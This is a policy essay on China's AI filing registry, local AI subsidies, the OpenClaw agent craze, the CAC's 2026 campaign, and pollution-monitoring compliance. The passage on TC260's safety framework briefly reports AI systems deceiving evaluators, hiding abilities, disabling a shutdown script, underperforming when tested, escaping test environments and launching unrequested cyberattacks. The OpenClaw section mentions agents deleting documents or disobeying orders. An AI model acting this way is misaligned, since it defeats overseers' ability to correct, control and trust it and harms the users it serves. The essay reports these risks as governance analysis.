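In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up with filings and was considering a full review only for high-risk models. It had already relaxed its checks on data exports that spring, partly because it could not process all the applications. In August the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "optimize" the filing process and lower its cost to companies.

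The CAC has since accepted filings at a much higher rate. It accepted 64 generative AI filings in 2023 and 238 in 2024 (about 20 a month). In September and October 2026 it accepted 133, or more than 66 a month. Singer and Sheehan take the early part of this rise as a sign that officials had grown confident in their ability to control models' output. Easier tests, better-prepared companies or more staff could also explain it, and the CAC has published nothing that would show which did.

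### Why the counts differ

Published figures for the registry range from hundreds to thousands. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counted 3,739 generative AI tools in April 2025, with 250 to 300 more added each month. Cui, Fang and colleagues' *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (2026) gives a total of 663 for December 2025. Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports an official total of 988 by the end of June 2026.

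| Date | Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | Generative AI filings | Bit Wise |
| April 2025 | 3,739 | 3,234 deep synthesis records and 505 generative AI records | Trivium China |
| November 2025 | More than 6,000 | Deep synthesis and generative AI records | Qian |
| 1 December 2025 | 663 | Generative AI filings | Cui and colleagues |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | Generative AI filings (plus 598 local registrations) | Yicai |
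| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | Generative AI filings (plus 955 local registrations) | Cyberspace Administration of China |

The large figures include ordinary filings under the deep synthesis rules, while the small ones cover only services that went through the harder procedure. Trivium's count of 505 generative AI records probably includes some local registrations, because the CAC had accepted only 302 filings by the end of 2024.

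Suppose a company trains one model and uses it in a chatbot, a photo editor and a tool for business customers. A bank then builds an assistant that calls the model. The company's model adds one entry to the CAC's main list, and the bank's assistant adds one local registration. The company's three products may also add three deep synthesis records, which would bring the total to five entries for one model.

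A company's number of records therefore depends more on how many products it sells than on how advanced its AI is. Trivium found 66 records for Alibaba and its affiliates but only three for DeepSeek. Companies also have a reason to file more because many local governments pay them for filings.

The official figures show that the CAC can process a lot of paperwork, but none of them shows how many services should have filed and did not, so the rate of formal compliance is unknown.

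### What a filing leaves out

A filing usually covers a family of models. DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning model R1, for example, share one entry under the name DeepSeek. Officials meant the deep synthesis filings to track updates, but Qian found that only a few developers refiled after updating their models in 2022 and 2023. The model that officials tested may therefore be quite different from the one people use today. Officials may learn about some of the changes through informal contact with companies, but outsiders cannot verify this.

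Qian also notes that the registry leaves out AI that companies use only internally, research that isn't public (including military research) and services that Chinese companies run abroad. A developer could therefore use a model with dangerous hacking abilities inside the company for a year without having to file it.

The reviews also delay every new public product in the country. Filings for products built on existing models surged about three months after DeepSeek released R1, and filings for new models surged about six months after. Qian would expect roughly these lags, given the time companies needed to build the products and models and officials needed to review them. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may launch abroad first or focus on business customers to avoid the wait. If the reviews catch few important problems, the delay is a mistake that affects everyone at once, as the previous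 section predicted for central rules.

### An independent test of the models

Cui and colleagues, computer scientists and lawyers at Tongji University in Shanghai, published one of the few independent measurements of whether models' answers comply with the rules. They asked 20 models 2,303 questions in Chinese. They took 2,100 from a set by Fudan University and a state standards institute, and wrote the other 203 about the Chinese constitution.

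Three AI models judged the answers by majority vote, using guidance distilled from legal experts' corrections. On a sample of 249 questions, their verdicts on compliance matched the majority view of three other legal experts 98.8% of the time. Those experts agreed with each other much less, often differing on whether an answer complied. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

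Cui and colleagues list exact scores for ten of the models:

| Chinese models | Compliant answers | Foreign models | Compliant answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 98.0% | Claude 4.5 | 98.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 96.8% | GPT-5.1 | 95.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.6% | Gemma 2 27B | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 86.4% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.2% |
| Yi 34B | 73.2% | Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% |

A foreign model has the best score. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes GPT, do not offer their services in mainland China, so neither had to pass a Chinese filing. Five of the eleven foreign models in the study met the compliance threshold. Among these ten models, the Chinese average is 89.2% and the foreign average is 88.6%.

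Good scores by Chinese models are therefore weak evidence that the filing system works. Developers elsewhere also try to prevent much of what the standard forbids, such as discrimination and incitement to violence. The Chinese models did score clearly higher on questions about socialist values and the constitution. Officials' reviews may well have caused that lead, although companies subject to Chinese censorship might train their models this way anyway.

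The study has other limits. It didn't compare models before and after review. DeepSeek 7B is a small early model, so its score shows little about DeepSeek's current service. Some models scored well partly by refusing borderline questions, which makes them less useful. Because the Fudan questions have been public since 2024, developers could have trained their newer models on them.

The first independent measurement of the registry came more than two years after the generative AI rules took effect. It covered content and did not check whether a filed model could help someone build a weapon.

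### A framework for frontier risks

The Chinese government has begun to write about such dangers elsewhere. On 14 September 2026, TC260 released the third version of its AI safety framework, prepared under the CAC's guidance, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported. The first two versions date from 2024 and 2025.

The second version already warned that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the version's remedy unsatisfying because it only called for stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from such models.

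TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more specific about what can go wrong. It describes models that acquire permissions and outside resources without authorization, deceive evaluators and hide their abilities. It mentions reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems. It warns of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that pursue a legitimate goal by starting cyberattacks nobody asked for. The preface adds that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that its pace and direction might escape human control.

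The 31 categories leave out these frontier risks. The framework also calls for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, though it still names innovation and development as the top priority.

In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng says that the framework is "not mandatory", but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. It has no date of entry into force.

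That could change quickly. TC260's list of 31 risks is also only a technical document, but companies follow it because they need the CAC to accept their filings. If the CAC added tests for deception or resistance to shutdown to the filing, new public chatbots would have to undergo them within months, without a legislative vote. The tests would still not apply to models that companies keep to themselves.

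## How Chinese local governments carry out AI policy

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) needs provincial and city officials to apply many of its rules. Beijing gives those officials more instructions than they have the staff to carry out, so they have to choose which ones to take seriously. Their choices depend largely on how their superiors judge their performance.

### What gets a local official promoted

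The party committee one level up sets targets for a local leader and usually decides whether the leader is promoted. *State Capacity and Local Agent Control in China* (Maria Edin, 2003) distinguishes soft targets, hard targets and priority targets with "veto power". Growth and tax revenue were typically hard targets. Public order was a priority target, so a large protest could cancel out a year of good results.

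Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou, in *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (2005), found that provincial leaders with faster-growing economies were more likely to be promoted between 1979 and 1995. Other scholars have disputed how much growth matters near the top of government. Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan, in *Does Performance Matter?* (2018), found that growth mattered more for promotion at lower levels. Districts, which are near the bottom, pay many of China's AI subsidies.

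Local agencies also answer to more than one authority. A city's internet office, for example, takes guidance from the CAC, but the city's leaders control its budget and staff. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied decisions about energy projects such as the Three Gorges Dam. They found that ministries and provinces often had equal rank and could not give each other orders, so they had to bargain. Political scientists call this *fragmented authoritarianism*.

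Kevin O'Brien and Lianjiang Li asked in *Selective Policy Implementation in Rural China* (1999) why rural officials enforced unpopular policies, such as birth control, while neglecting popular ones, such as village elections. Much of their answer was that superiors could easily count births and taxes but could not easily tell whether officials treated villagers fairly. In *selective implementation*, the same official carries out the orders that superiors measure and neglects the rest.

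AI safety does badly under such a system. Suppose a company in Longgang, a district of Shenzhen with about four million people, releases a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to users all over China. If the harm is spread evenly, only about 0.3% of the victims live in Longgang, while the district gets the jobs and some of the taxes. A strict inspection might drive the company to another district. Longgang's leaders would suffer if a scandal were traced back to them, which gives them a reason to prevent scandals, but not necessarily to prevent harm that doesn't cause one.

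### Rewards for filings

Local leaders have reason to promote one safety requirement, registering AI services with the CAC, because they can count the filings. Qian reports that Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward for filing a model from 2 million yuan in 2023 to 5 million in 2025. Dozens of cities in the five leading provinces pay between 500,000 and 5 million yuan per filing. The top reward, about $715,000, is more than the roughly $535,000 that the developer MiniMax reported spending on rented computing power to train its M1 model.

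Shenzhen's Longgang district offers up to 500,000 yuan for each model that completes the national filing, up to 2 million per company per year, according to its *深圳市龙岗区关于支持人工智能产业引领高质量发展若干措施（修订稿）*. In Guangzhou, Haizhu district pays up to 1 million yuan for a company's first generative AI filing and up to 200,000 for its first filing under the easier algorithm procedures. *单项扶持最高500万元！广州海珠出台人工智能OPC创新发展措施* (羊城晚报, 2026) reports that Haizhu linked these rewards in June 2026 to a new programme for AI businesses with at most ten people.

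Qian notes that many local governments now cite the number of filed models as a sign of innovation or competitiveness. This number is convincing because a central agency, the CAC, accepts the filings. A district can choose its own definition of an "innovative AI company", but it can't add a model to the CAC's list by itself. Local governments are therefore measuring the success of industrial policy with a procedure meant mainly to control what chatbots tell the public.

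Rewards for filing may help or hurt. Suppose filing would cost a small company 400,000 yuan in testing and staff time, and its chatbot would earn only 100,000 yuan. A reward of 1 million yuan would leave the company 700,000 yuan ahead. The reward brings another product under review if the company would otherwise have launched the chatbot without filing. But if the company would otherwise have dropped the idea, the district has paid for a chatbot that hardly anyone wants. The count of filings rises by one in both cases, so it doesn't show which one happened.

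The rewards may also create a conflict of interest, because the offices that handle filings belong to provinces that want more filings. I expect some pressure on reviewers to be lenient, though there is no public evidence that any office has given in to it.

Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang account for over 80% of the models in Qian's data, and the top three for over 60%. Qian attributes this partly to subsidies and partly to local wealth and talent. These causes are hard to separate, because rich places can afford large rewards and would attract AI companies even without them. A better test would compare similar districts before and after one of them raised its reward.

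### OpenClaw in March 2026

Officials' incentives are easier to see when central bodies disagree about a technology. OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that lets an AI model act on a user's computer, for example by answering email or booking restaurants. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025, and it became a craze in China the following March. *‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026), whose title refers to OpenClaw's logo, describes how nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have the program installed.

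District governments offered subsidies in the same days in which central bodies issued warnings:

| 2026 | Local governments | Central bodies |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March | Longgang publishes a draft with ten measures | |
| 8 March | | The industry ministry issues a security alert |
| 9 March | Wuxi's high-tech zone publishes a draft | |
| 10 March | Longhua, another Shenzhen district, publishes a draft on AI agents | |
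| By 11 March | | State agencies and state-owned companies reportedly receive notices restricting OpenClaw |
| 11 March | | The National Vulnerability Database issues guidance |
| 14 March | Longgang hosts an OpenClaw conference | |
| 31 March | | A standards committee opens a draft guideline for comment |
| 17 April | | The national cyber emergency team issues an advisory |
| 8 May | | Three central bodies issue a policy on AI agents |

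The Longgang District government's draft *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施* proposed to cover up to 40% of a company's spending on OpenClaw projects, capped at 2 million yuan a year. It would also subsidize free installation and "lobster boxes", which are storage devices that run AI. The "OPC" in the title stands for one-person company, a business in which a single founder uses AI agents in place of employees. The draft promised data stripped of sensitive details, but none of its ten measures required companies to configure OpenClaw securely.

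Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan (Caixin Global, *Chinese Cities Race to Build AI Agent Hubs Around OpenClaw*, 2026), and Longhua offered up to 20 million for key projects (Shenzhen Daily, *Longhua unveils draft policy to accelerate AI agent industry*, 2026). Changshu, Hefei's high-tech zone and districts of Hangzhou and Nanjing soon followed with their own packages. *China's OpenClaw push* (Cheng, 2026) found the packages nearly identical and argued that these places had begun to compete over how many agents were running on their territory.

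### Were the districts disobeying?

Most of the central warnings were not binding. The industry ministry warned users that default or improper settings could lead to cyberattacks and data leaks, EyeShenzhen (2026) reported. heise online's *AI bot hype in China* describes an early notice from the national emergency team as advice to authorities, state-owned companies and banks. The standards committee's text was still a draft when its consultation closed on 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity standard practice guidelines for deployment and use of openclaw-type intelligent agents* (2026).

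The notices to state bodies were probably binding on their recipients, but they are known mainly from anonymous sources in a Bloomberg report, which The Star republished as *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Some notices banned employees from installing OpenClaw on office computers and on personal phones that used the company's network, while others only required prior approval. Parashuraman (2026) noted in *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* that Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

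Even if the report is accurate, it describes limits on state bodies, while the districts were mostly subsidizing private companies, so there is no good reason to call the subsidies disobedience. Central policies also supported what the districts were doing. The Standard reported that Longgang presented its draft as part of an "AI plus" plan in line with national priorities through 2030. The state-backed National Supercomputing Internet Platform gave each OpenClaw user 10 million free tokens (the units of text that AI models process), according to China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom*. This looks like fragmented authoritarianism. Security agencies urged caution, other parts of the state encouraged adoption, and the districts followed the guidance that suited their targets.

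It is harder to tell whether use inside government broke the notices. Longgang's draft listed "smart government" among the fields in which OpenClaw projects could win awards. China Daily (2026) reported on 14 March that officials in Shenzhen's Futian district were running an agent nicknamed "Government Lobster" on a government network. An official at the supplier said the agent was securely integrated and used the existing cloud protections. This use might have violated one of the stricter notices if Futian had received one, but if the district only needed approval, it may have had it.

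Longgang District can follow central limits when they clearly apply. During a consultation on its general AI measures, someone proposed paying local companies up to 5 million yuan for attracting other AI companies to the district. The district government's *公众意见采纳情况表* shows that officials rejected this, quoting a party decision against illegal investment incentives. But the refusal also saved the district money, so the case is weak evidence that Longgang obeys central limits.

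### What became of the drafts

Longgang's draft was open for comment until 6 April and left its starting date blank. The district does not seem to have issued a final version. On 30 May it announced upgraded AI policies and raised its annual support fund to 160 million yuan. The official account of the announcement, Longgang Media Convergence Group's *Longgang rolls out new projects to fuel AI development* (2026), does not mention OpenClaw. It is unclear what happened to the drafts in Wuxi, Hefei and Changshu.

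Support for one-person companies outlasted the enthusiasm for one program. Guangdong adopted a provincial plan for them on 16 March, according to *18 measures to boost OPC!* (2026). Haizhu's programme followed in June and one in Beijing in July. Local governments may thus have used the drafts to claim a place in a new industry quickly, leaving the details for later.

On 8 May the CAC, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry jointly issued opinions on AI agents, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *《智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见》答记者问* (2026). CFR's *China’s platform economy is an AI deployment engine* reports that the opinions encourage safe deployment and describe nineteen uses for agents. This central government policy came 62 days after Longgang's draft.

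That speed counts against the prediction that a central government learns of problems late. Regulators had voiced concerns about OpenClaw before Longgang published its draft. They probably didn't need local officials to report the problem, because security researchers could examine the code and users complained online about agents that deleted documents or disobeyed orders. Beijing might have taken much longer to learn of a flaw that only local officials could see.

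### DeepSeek in government offices

Local governments had rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models a year earlier. After the company released R1 in January 2025, they used its models to draft documents, analyse data, answer questions from the public and draw up policies, according to Nikkei Asia's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China’s local governments*. That February, Futian announced 70 "digital employees" built on DeepSeek. The Government Lobster of 2026 was the second version of this project.

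An official in an eastern province told Nikkei Asia that many such moves were "simply following the trend". Her province had little AI industry to build on, but its government might appear to lag behind if it did not talk about AI all the time. By March 2026 her office had mostly switched to ByteDance's Doubao, which suited its daily work better. This is one anonymous official's account, but it fits the incentives, since officials get credit as soon as they announce a new AI system and few superiors check a year later whether anyone still uses it.

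The hurry created security risks, although it's hard to say how many of them affected governments. In early 2025 the Chinese security company Qi An Xin scanned for servers running Ollama, a program that many organizations used to run DeepSeek on their own machines. It found 6,449 active servers, 88.9% of which were open to the internet without protection. Outsiders could have used the computing power of these exposed servers for free or tampered with their models. Qi An Xin did not break the figure down by owner, so it only shows how carelessly people in general installed these systems. There is no comparable public count of mistakes that DeepSeek made in government work.

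In October 2025 the CAC and the planning commission issued guidelines for AI models in government. The agencies told offices to use models as assistants and not to leave decisions to them, to check for invented answers, and to keep state secrets out of unclassified systems. Counties were in principle supposed to use the models and computing power of higher levels of government instead of building their own. The guidelines came about eight months after the rush began, when many offices had already bought their systems.

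The delay fits the prediction about late correction better than the OpenClaw episode does. It may matter that the users were the governments themselves. Few officials would want to report that the system their leaders had just announced was wasteful or gave wrong answers.

### The 2026 campaign against AI misuse

Local officials attend to subsidies and new software with little prompting from Beijing, but they neglect checking whether companies follow the rules. The central government therefore uses *campaign enforcement*, in which it orders short, intense drives against violations instead of supervising steadily. During a campaign, which lasts a few months, superiors ask local officials about these checks and count them.

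The CAC started its latest campaign on AI in April 2026. *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (王, 2026) reported that the first phase dealt with missing registrations, weak safety reviews and content filters, tampering with training data, and faulty labels. The second phase focused on uses of AI such as spreading false information, impersonating others or harming minors.

Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) gives 5.61 million removed items and action against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps by 2 September, without separating the two phases. But 香港中通社's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) lists the first phase separately and shows that these figures cover only the second:

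| | First phase | Second phase, to 2 September | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items of content removed | over 6 million | over 5.61 million | over 11.6 million |
| Accounts penalized | over 26,000 | over 49,000 | over 75,000 |
| Websites, apps and other AI products | over 14,000 | over 2,400 | over 16,400 |

In the first phase, the CAC acted against 14,000 products, almost nine times the 1,586 that had filed nationally or registered locally by the end of June. Many of the 14,000 will have broken rules other than the filing requirements, and some were small websites or single agents that might not need their own filing. Still, the number suggests that even formal compliance was far from complete almost three years after the generative AI rules took effect. The earlier prediction of high formal compliance under central orders may hold for large companies but looks doubtful for small ones.

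Campaigns also have to be repeated. In the first phase of a similar drive in 2025, the CAC reported action against about 3,500 AI products, a quarter of the 2026 figure. The number may have risen because companies went back to ignoring the rules once the pressure eased, but it is equally possible that there were many more AI products to inspect or that officials looked harder. All these figures come from the CAC and measure what officials did, not whether people saw less harmful content afterwards. A million removed items might also include many copies of the same post.

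The CAC acknowledged that regions took different approaches. In the first phase, Beijing's authorities combined platforms' own checks with regular monitoring and technical screening, while Shanghai's varied their approach by type of platform and improved the system for reporting violations. In the second phase, Beijing told platforms to detect new variants of banned material, while Shanghai pushed them to audit themselves and published material on AI risks for the public. The CAC praised local offices for adapting to local conditions, so it clearly accepts this variation. But the differences it described were in method, and it published no regional figures that would show whether some places were stricter than others.

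A few large companies did much of the checking. Huawei added app store checks on whether generative AI services were registered and labelled. Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo also tightened their vetting, and the stores rechecked apps they already listed. These checks may matter more than the removals, because an app store can keep checking every new app after the campaign ends, whereas a district office is likely to move on to the next priority.

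### Experiment or evasion?

The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann sees local variation as one of the Chinese system's strengths. In *From Local Experiments to National Policy* (2008), he described how the central government sets broad goals, lets selected places try different methods, and spreads those that work. Shenzhen grew out of one such experiment, which tested foreign investment. On this view, China gets some of the learning that a pluralistic system offers, while the central government keeps the power to end a failed trial.

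The more critical view is that officials do what benefits them, neglect the rest, and call it an experiment. The OpenClaw drafts don't fit either description well. The districts published them and asked for comments, which officials trying to evade a rule would be unlikely to do. But it is a poor experiment when six places offer nearly the same subsidies within days of each other, before anyone knows the results. If the subsidies are a bad idea, all six have made the same mistake, much like the regions that copy each other in the earlier calculation.

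Planned experiments can also give misleading results. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Shaoda Wang and David Yang, 2021) covers 633 policy experiments between 1980 and 2020, more than 80% of which were in places that were economically better off than average. Local leaders hoping for promotion also put in extra resources that other places could not match later. The central government did not fully account for either bias when it judged the results.

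Zhejiang, the home province of Alibaba and DeepSeek, began something closer to Heilmann's model in October 2026. Five provincial departments chose Hangzhou, Ningbo, Wenzhou and Jiaxing to pilot support for one-person AI companies (汪, 2026, *浙江五部门出台十条扶持举措 杭甬温嘉率先试点*). The companies must still complete AI filings, but the province will explore "sandbox" supervision (companies test products under relaxed rules while officials watch) and draw up a list of minor violations that bring no penalty. This leniency has a basis in national law, which already exempts minor offenders from penalties if they correct the violation promptly and cause no harm.

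Whether anyone learns from the pilot depends on what officials record. They could compare security incidents and user complaints in the four cities with those in similar cities that supervise more strictly. Beijing's city government announced in July that its own programme aims for at least 10 communities for one-person companies and 500 companies supported by the end of the year, according to 千龙网's *新商学政策｜北京OPC行动方案推出“1231”资源支持，具体有哪些？* (2026). These targets are less encouraging, because a city could meet both without finding out whether any of the companies' products were safe.

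## Pollution orders in China, where compliance was measured independently

The CAC's campaign figures cover what officials did, and outsiders cannot check them. China's pollution orders passed down a similar chain of ministries, provinces and cities, and local officials' careers depended on the results, but air and water are easier to check. A satellite can measure the sulphur dioxide above a power plant regardless of what the plant's manager reports, and a foreign embassy can put an air monitor on its roof. Researchers could therefore measure how far local reports differed from actual pollution, while hardly anyone has managed a similar check for AI rules.

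### Blue-sky days

In the 2000s, Chinese cities measured their own air quality and sent the results to Beijing. A day counted as a "blue-sky day" if the city's air pollution index stayed below 100. Between 2006 and 2010, a city earned the full 20 points for air quality in its annual environmental assessment if more than 85% of its days were blue-sky days. A city at 80% got 18.2 points, so it needed about 18 more blue-sky days a year to earn all 20.

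Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, looked for cheating in confidential daily data from 113 cities for 2001 to 2010. They reasoned that nobody controls the weather, so days just below the pollution limit should be about as common as days just above it. If officials lower readings that are slightly over the limit, there will be too many days just below it and too few just above. For PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across), which caused most of the bad days, 61 cities had a suspicious break at the limit, compared with about six expected by chance. The pattern did not appear at two other pollution levels that carried no reward.

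A city can gain blue-sky days without falsifying data by closing factories or restricting driving for a while. Ghanem and Zhang argue that this would move many days below the limit but could not create a sharp break in the readings there, because no city can control its air quality that precisely. Their test would not detect a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading.

They then compared 13 pairs of neighbouring cities on days with similar weather and visibility. In nine pairs, the reported pollution differed in ways that suggest manipulation. These differences appeared mostly on clear days with little wind, when residents were less able to see that a report was false than on smoggy days.

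### What changed when the monitors became automatic

In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly pollution readings, which were typically higher than the official ones. As public distrust grew, the central government built a network that sent each station's readings to Beijing in real time and flagged stations whose readings differed from those of nearby stations. It ordered 74 cities to join by 1 January 2013 and another 116 by 1 January 2014. The stations kept the same equipment for measuring PM10, so only the reporting of PM10 readings changed.

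That made the switch a natural test of the older reports. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem*, compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after the day each city switched. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level after automation. Satellite and US consulate readings did not jump, so the increase came from more honest reporting rather than dirtier air. Reported levels remained about a quarter to a third higher for up to a year after the switch.

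Cities differed in how much pollution they hid. Of the 74 that Greenstone and colleagues could analyse individually, 33 had a statistically clear jump in reported pollution when monitoring was automated, and in 12 the estimated jump was more than 75 micrograms per cubic metre. Poorer and dirtier cities tended to hide more. Ghanem and Zhang found stronger signs of cheating in richer cities, but their method detects small changes near the limit, while the jump at automation captures hidden pollution of any size.

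False reports also affected people outside government. Online searches for anti-haze masks roughly tripled after automated pollution monitoring began. The government also publicized air pollution more at that time, so better data may explain only part of the increase.

Automatic monitors made cheating harder but did not end it. Police arrested five environmental officials in Xi'an in October 2016 for sabotage that included stuffing cotton yarn into air monitors, according to Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017). That December, China's top court and prosecutors made tampering with monitoring equipment a crime. RT Magazine's *Local Monitoring Stations Under-Report Air Pollution in China* describes a study that still found significant differences between the readings of local stations and US monitors in five large cities.

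### Power plants under a strict limit

From 1 July 2014, China's existing coal power plants had to meet tighter limits on sulphur dioxide. In most places the limit fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre of exhaust gas. In crowded, heavily polluted regions, such as the area around Beijing, it fell to 50. Instruments in the chimneys uploaded hourly readings to public websites.

Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared those readings with NASA satellite measurements of the air within 35 kilometres of each plant. They used 35 plants in four provinces that had few other power plants nearby. The paper gives the changes in log points, which the table converts to percentages:

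| New limit | Change in plants' own readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|
| 200 mg | −28% | −19% |
| 50 mg | −40% | about zero |

Under the milder limit, plants reduced their pollution. When Karplus and colleagues looked only at the most isolated plants, the pollution reported by the plants and the pollution measured by satellite fell by almost the same amount. Under the strict limit, plants reported a larger drop that the satellite did not detect.

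Some managers may have falsified or left out readings. The penalties for false data had historically been lower than those for breaking the limit, so managers whose plants couldn't comply had a reason to falsify it. Plants may also have shifted production to boilers without monitors, in which case even accurate readings would have understated their total emissions.

The evidence on the strict limit is thin, however. Only about a fifth of the observations come from the regions subject to it, and the satellite estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real fall of up to about 17%. Cheating was also far from universal, since nearly half the plants in those regions were still reporting in June 2016 that they had not met the limit.

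These results refine the earlier prediction that independent checks would find worse compliance than official reports do. The gap between the two seems to depend on how hard the order is to obey. Plants made real cuts when Beijing asked for something most of them could do, but some of the cuts they reported didn't happen when it asked for much more.

### Clean water next to the monitor

Local officials can also meet a target without faking anything and still defeat its purpose. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, by He, Wang and Zhang, studied factories near 161 river monitoring stations between 2000 and 2007. A station detects pollution only from upstream, so a factory just downstream can pollute without affecting the station's readings. Hydrologists had mostly chosen the sites for scientific reasons, so factories on either side can be compared fairly.

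Until 2003, polluting factories just upstream and just downstream of the monitoring stations had equal productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital. That year the central government set water quality targets for the stations and began to link the readings to officials' promotions. Over the whole period, the upstream factories emitted 52–57% less organic pollution than the downstream ones. The upstream factories installed more treatment equipment and ran for about 200 fewer hours a year. Their productivity was at least 24% lower. Officials left factories alone beyond about five kilometres upstream, where pollution mostly disperses before it reaches the station.

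The factories report their own emissions, which is a weakness in the evidence, although the law forbids officials to punish a factory based on that data. The productivity figures come from a separate survey and support the same conclusion.

The gap was much larger in cities whose leaders could still be promoted. It was also larger at automated stations, probably because officials there could no longer alter the readings and had to press factories to pollute less instead. Better monitoring therefore actually changed behaviour, but mainly where the stations could detect the change.

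The orders still did a lot of good. Average water quality at the stations improved by more than 0.6 of a grade on a six-grade scale between 2002 and 2007, although He and colleagues' results suggest that the rivers as a whole improved less than that. They estimate that the whole effort cost more than 800 billion yuan.

### How quickly the air improved

The strongest evidence for central orders is the fall in air pollution after 2013. The average concentration of PM2.5, the finer particles that do the most damage to health, fell from 68 micrograms per cubic metre that year to 28 in 2025, according to Caixin Global's *China Tightens Air Quality Standards for First Time in 14 Years* (2026). Much of the fall came early. China Daily's *Change in the air* reports that Beijing's concentration fell from 89.5 in 2013 to 58 in 2017, beating its target of 60, and that the wider region around the capital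 improved by almost 40%.

The official series starts when the automatic network did, so it doesn't depend on cities' earlier, less reliable reports. The University of Chicago's Air Quality Life Index, which relies on satellite data, also shows a large fall in particulate pollution, of 40.8% between 2014 and 2023. AQLI (2025) attributes the whole of the worldwide decline since 2014 to China. EPIC's *China's Air Quality Policies Have Swiftly Reduced Pollution, Improved Life Expectancy* estimates that the average Chinese citizen will live two years longer if the improvement lasts.

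Progress has slowed since. CREA's *China H1 2026 Air quality review* found that the share of good-air days in provincial capitals fell from 83.1% to 81.4% in the first half of 2026. Even so, few governments have improved effective compliance so much so quickly.

### The winter without coal

The same drive for clean air produced a mistake that reached 28 northern cities in a few months. Many homes there burned coal for heating, and the government wanted them to switch to gas or electricity before the winter of 2017. Radio Free Asia's *China's Fuel Fiasco Leaves Citizens in The Cold*, from a broadcaster funded by the US government, gives most of the dates:

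| 2017 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March | A plan for the 28 cities tells four of them to ban small coal furnaces by the end of October |
| 24 August | The environment ministry requires 3 million households to switch |
| Mid-September | The plan becomes a ban on coal heating in all 28 cities |
| 16 October | The national planning agency warns that gas will run short at peak demand |
| Mid-November | The heating season begins |
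| 4 December | The ministry allows coal again where the switch is unfinished |
| 15 December | 96,000 households still have no heat |

Local officials did more than the ministry had asked. The cities had switched about 3.94 million households by late December, nearly 800,000 more than planned, according to Caixin Global's *4 Million North China Homes Told to Kick Coal Habit* (2018). Hebei, the province around Beijing, converted 2.3 million households to gas against a target of 1.8 million. "Everyone's job is linked to whether we can meet the target," an inspector in another province told Reuters in *Chinese officials point fingers as gasification crisis worsens*, carried by VnExpress. Ambition may not explain all of Hebei's excess, because people who knew the plan told Caixin that its target had left out about 700,000 families in the most polluted cities.

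Workers often removed the old stoves before the new heating worked. Caixin Global's *Farmers Freeze as Coal Cleanup Campaign Backfires* (2017) found that in one Hebei village of about 300 households, only half the homes told to dismantle their stoves had gas heating. In Quyang county, also in Hebei, 11 of 300 schools had no heat on 5 December, and one held classes outside in the sun because the classrooms were colder. Some pupils showed symptoms of frostbite, according to Hou and Zhang's *Ministry demands action over delayed school heating* (2017). Hong Kong Free Press (2017) reported that a hospital serving 3,000 patients in the city of Baoding received about 13% of the gas it needed.

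The ministry withdrew the ban 102 days after its August plan and about three weeks into the heating season. A legislature would rarely repeal anything that fast. But the reversal came seven weeks after the planning agency's warning, and some people inside the state had seen the problem earlier. In early spring, an official at the state oil company Sinopec predicted that gas demand would grow twice as fast as most forecasts assumed, but colleagues dismissed the prediction. In June, managers at PetroChina, another state company, rejected a similar forecast. Counts of new gas projects went from county to city to province to central departments, and reached the suppliers when it was almost too late to adjust. This late discovery followed by quick repeal fits the earlier argument.

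The ministry sent its letter on 4 December, a day before China Youth Daily reported on the school, so that report did not prompt the letter. *Ministry: Coal can be used to warm public* (Hou and Zhang, 2017) says the ministry made the letter public on 7 December. The outcry over pictures of the freezing pupils may explain why it did so.

Some homes stayed cold after the rule changed because families whose stoves were gone could not go back to coal, and officials had cracked down on sellers of cheap coal. The 96,000 households without heat on 15 December were about 2.4% of those that had switched. The mistaken order covered all 28 cities, but the worst harm fell on a small share of their residents. That share comes from the ministry's own count, though, and the number of households without heat was probably higher before the reversal.

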